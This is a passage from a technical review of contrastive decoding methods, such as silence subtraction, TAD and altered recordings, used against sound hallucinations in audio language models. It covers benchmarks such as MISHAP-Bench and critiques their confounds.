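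Even that gain could come partly from a better balance of "yes" and "no" answers. When Hsu and colleagues tested different subtraction strengths on the random set, the share of "yes" answers fell from 82.6 percent without the subtraction to 59.6 percent at a = 1 and 39.0 percent at a = 2. Accuracy peaked at a = 1.5, where the share was 49.4 percent, almost exactly the true share.

Grace and colleagues tested silent-audio subtraction on a different set of questions about whether a sound is present. With Hsu and colleagues' prompt, Qwen2-Audio answered "yes" to 90.4 percent of the questions and was right on 56.9 percent. Asking for "exactly one word: yes or no" reduced the share of "yes" answers to 71.0 percent and raised accuracy to 67.9 percent. Subtracting the silent run added 14.0 points of accuracy with the old prompt but only 4.5 with the new one, so a few extra words in the prompt could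 replace about two thirds of the subtraction's benefit.

Yin and colleagues built sham methods for images. One prompted the model to answer "yes" if possible, and another switched close decisions to "yes". Both produced gains comparable to those of contrastive decoding. The equivalent control for audio would subtract the same constant from the score for "yes" on every question, which would show how much of the gain depends on the silent run.

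### A gate on the first token

Chang and colleagues designed TAD, short for token-adaptive decoding, because audio-aware decoding uses the same strength however much evidence the recording provides. Call the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no" the margin, and the margin with the recording minus the margin with silence the gain. Audio-aware decoding changes the margin to

margin with the recording + a × gain

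Suppose the margin is 2.0 with the recording and 1.9 with silence. The recording contributes almost nothing, yet the adjusted margin is 2.1 at a = 1 and 2.2 at a = 2, so the answer stays "yes" at any strength. VCD has the same weakness with words like "frisbee".

If the gain is below 0.2, TAD treats a "yes" as doubtful and subtracts a further 2.5 from the logit of every form of "yes". In this example, that changes the margin to −0.4 and the answer to "no". The gain is a counterfactual-effect score, the same quantity as Bendre and colleagues' shift but with silence in place of noise.

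In other respects, TAD is less adaptive than its name suggests. The gate applies only to the first token, the value of a stays fixed, and the extra penalty can only push toward "no". TAD also works only if the question has a safe alternative answer. In a free description, a warning about "dog" would not indicate what to write instead.

On the random set, TAD's gain seems to involve better discrimination between present and absent sounds. With TAD, Qwen2-Audio accepted 84.4 percent of the sounds that were present and rejected 85.8 percent of the absent ones, compared with 92.0 and 26.6 percent without correction. Chang and colleagues also computed ROC curves from the first token's probabilities, and TAD had a higher AUROC than audio-aware decoding or no correction on this set and on Clotho-AQA. A uniform push toward "no" would not change the ranking of the questions, so it would not change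 the AUROC. They report no ROC curves for the two harder sets or for Gemma-3n, their other model. Gemma-3n's accuracy on Clotho-AQA fell from 66.2 to 52.4 percent with TAD at a = 1, although its F1 rose from 0.551 to 0.647.

### Open questions in MISHAP-Bench

*MISHAP-Bench* (Soi, Segalini and colleagues, 2026) tested contrastive decoding on questions that need more than a yes or no. The benchmark has 12,000 questions about 3,000 clips of music, speech and other sounds. Half test for context hallucinations, or claims the audio doesn't support. An example is a question about how many times a cat meows in a clip that contains only a doorbell. The other half test for knowledge hallucinations, such as invented details about who made a recording. A language model judges whether each answer is grounded. It agreed with human labels on 90.1 percent of a sample, but that sample had also guided the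 design of the judge's instructions.

Soi and colleagues tested ten models, including Gemini 3.7 Flash, which hallucinated in 36.5 percent of its answers. They then tried four corrections on the eight models whose internals they could access. Their version of audio-aware decoding removes the audio from the input instead of replacing it with silence. The noise version adapts VCD. The other two leave the recording unchanged. MTI (minimal test-time intervention) adds the instruction "Ignore Audio" to the second run when the model is uncertain. DoLa (decoding by contrasting layers) subtracts predictions read from a middle layer of the model. The table gives the percentage of answers with a hallucination.

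| Model | No correction | Audio removed | Noise | MTI | DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 53.6 | 49.0 | 48.3 | 55.3 | 53.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 36.1 | 35.9 | 38.3 | 35.7 | 38.5 |
| Kimi-Audio | 50.5 | 32.8 | 49.3 | 51.3 | 45.9 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 64.2 | 48.9 | 61.2 | 66.2 | 66.7 |
| Step-Audio 2 mini | 71.8 | 68.5 | 67.4 | 74.2 | 66.7 |
| MiMo-Audio | 74.8 | 56.0 | 74.5 | 75.3 | 76.7 |
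| Qwen3-Omni | 63.6 | 54.3 | 64.4 | 63.6 | 62.4 |
| Covo-Audio | 61.3 | 43.6 | 61.9 | 68.3 | 60.1 |

Removing the audio lowered the rate for every model, from 59.5 to 48.6 percent on average, while none of the other methods changed the average by more than two points. But this is also the only method that adds the instruction to focus on the audio, and the results include no test of that instruction alone.

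A general push can distort results on this benchmark too, in this case a push toward caution. Every question contains a misleading premise or asks for something the model probably can't know, and the judge accepts "I can't tell" as grounded. A correction that made a model decline more often would therefore lower its hallucination rate, and the benchmark has no ordinary questions to show whether the model also declines when it could answer. The results by category give some reason to suspect this. For Kimi-Audio, removing the audio reduced knowledge hallucinations (from 43.3 to 24.4 percent) even more than context hallucinations (from 57.7 to 41.2 percent), although closer listening can't reveal facts such as who made a recording.

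Results from multiple-choice questions suggest the opposite. Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Contrastive Decoding Enhances Large Audio Language Models*, found that without audio, Qwen2.5-Omni's most likely first tokens included "Hmm" and "Sorry", so subtracting the no-audio scores discouraged hesitant answers. Contrastive decoding corrected 41 percent of the errors in which the model claimed to have received no audio and 34 percent of its guesses and refusals, but only 19 percent of its plain false assertions. These figures are averages over two versions of the method, one that removes the audio and one that adds noise.

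This may explain why different models improved more in the two studies. Removing the audio raised Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy on one set of multiple-choice questions from 69.6 to 82.7 percent, but barely changed its hallucination rate on MISHAP-Bench, where hesitation is often the right response. Audio Flamingo 3 gained little on multiple-choice questions, where plain assertions made up 99.5 percent of its errors, but improved by 15 points on MISHAP-Bench.

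### Choosing a different recording

Silence is one of many possible counterfactual recordings. Grace and colleagues tried 105 alterations, including filtering, reversing, shuffling and changing the pitch, and found that the best one depended on the question and the model. On questions about whether a sound was present, removing the audio worked best with Qwen2-Audio, increasing accuracy from 67.8 percent without correction to 72.4 percent, but raising the pitch by two octaves worked best with Audio Flamingo 3. On questions about the order of two sounds, playing the clip backward increased Audio Flamingo 3's accuracy from 74.7 to 81.4 percent, compared with 76.7 percent for removing the audio. A reversed clip contains roughly the same sounds in the wrong order, so the subtraction isolates the information the question is about. No alteration helped much with questions about the attributes of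 sounds.

Choosing the alteration that most changed the model's prediction did not work well. It favored extreme noise and pitch shifts, which suggests that a large effect can reflect an unfamiliar input as much as missing evidence. The same problem could affect detectors that score tokens by effect size.

A small network trained to choose among four options for each question did better, reaching 76.7 percent with Qwen2-Audio. But its training examples were labeled by which options led to the correct answer, and it took the model's hidden states after the question as input. It may therefore have learned to predict the answer and pick an option that produced it. Training the same network to answer "yes" or "no" directly would test this.

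### Labels for free descriptions

Results on yes-or-no questions don't show how well silence works on the descriptions that a token-level detector would check. *On the Audio Hallucinations in Large Audio-Video Language Models* (2024), an early study, labeled whole sentences and found that 33.2 percent were hallucinated because the models described sounds from the picture alone. For such models, the comparison run should replace the audio with silence but keep the picture, as a sound-only version of the M2K-VDG score would.

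Sun, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *From Attention to Semantics*, came closer to labelling individual tokens. They had three models describe recordings, extracted each phrase that names a sound, matched it to the tokens that express it, and checked it against the recording's annotations. The table shows results on 500 clips per model from AudioSet Strong, a collection of recordings annotated with sound events. Hallucinated sounds are given as a percentage of the kinds of sound mentioned, as in CHAIRᵢ for objects, and coverage is the percentage of annotated kinds of sound that the description includes.

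| Model | Hallucinated, plain | Hallucinated, audio-aware decoding | Coverage, plain | Coverage, audio-aware decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 22.7 | 20.6 | 31.8 | 34.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 30.5 | 28.9 | 35.5 | 38.4 |
| Step-Audio 2 mini | 19.7 | 20.6 | 30.5 | 29.1 |

Audio-aware decoding slightly improved two of the three models. Their coverage also rose, so they did not improve by naming fewer sounds. A push toward answering "no" can't explain this gain, but the gain is far smaller than those on yes-or-no questions.

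Sun, Lv and colleagues also used these labels to test detectors on Audio Flamingo 3, which hallucinated 38.7 percent of the sounds it named. On all the sounds it named, the AUPRC was 0.542 for perplexity, 0.581 for an entropy-based score, 0.473 for attention to the audio and 0.794 for their own detector. Their detector takes the parts of the recording that the model attended to, finds text with similar internal representations, and checks whether that text mentions the named sound. Its lead may be exaggerated because, according to the appendix, they selected the test clips after inspecting outcomes. The comparison doesn't include the change in a token's probability when silence replaces the recording, although audio-aware decoding already computes the logits needed for it.

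An example from Sun, Lv and colleagues suggests that a score based on complete silence would miss some hallucinations that depend on the recording. Audio Flamingo 3 described a recording of running water and people talking, but added a bleating goat. The researchers silenced the moments the model had attended to most for the goat and had it describe the clip again. The new description left out both the goat and the real water. The false goat apparently depended on something in the recording, so it would probably have scored as well supported in a comparison with complete silence.
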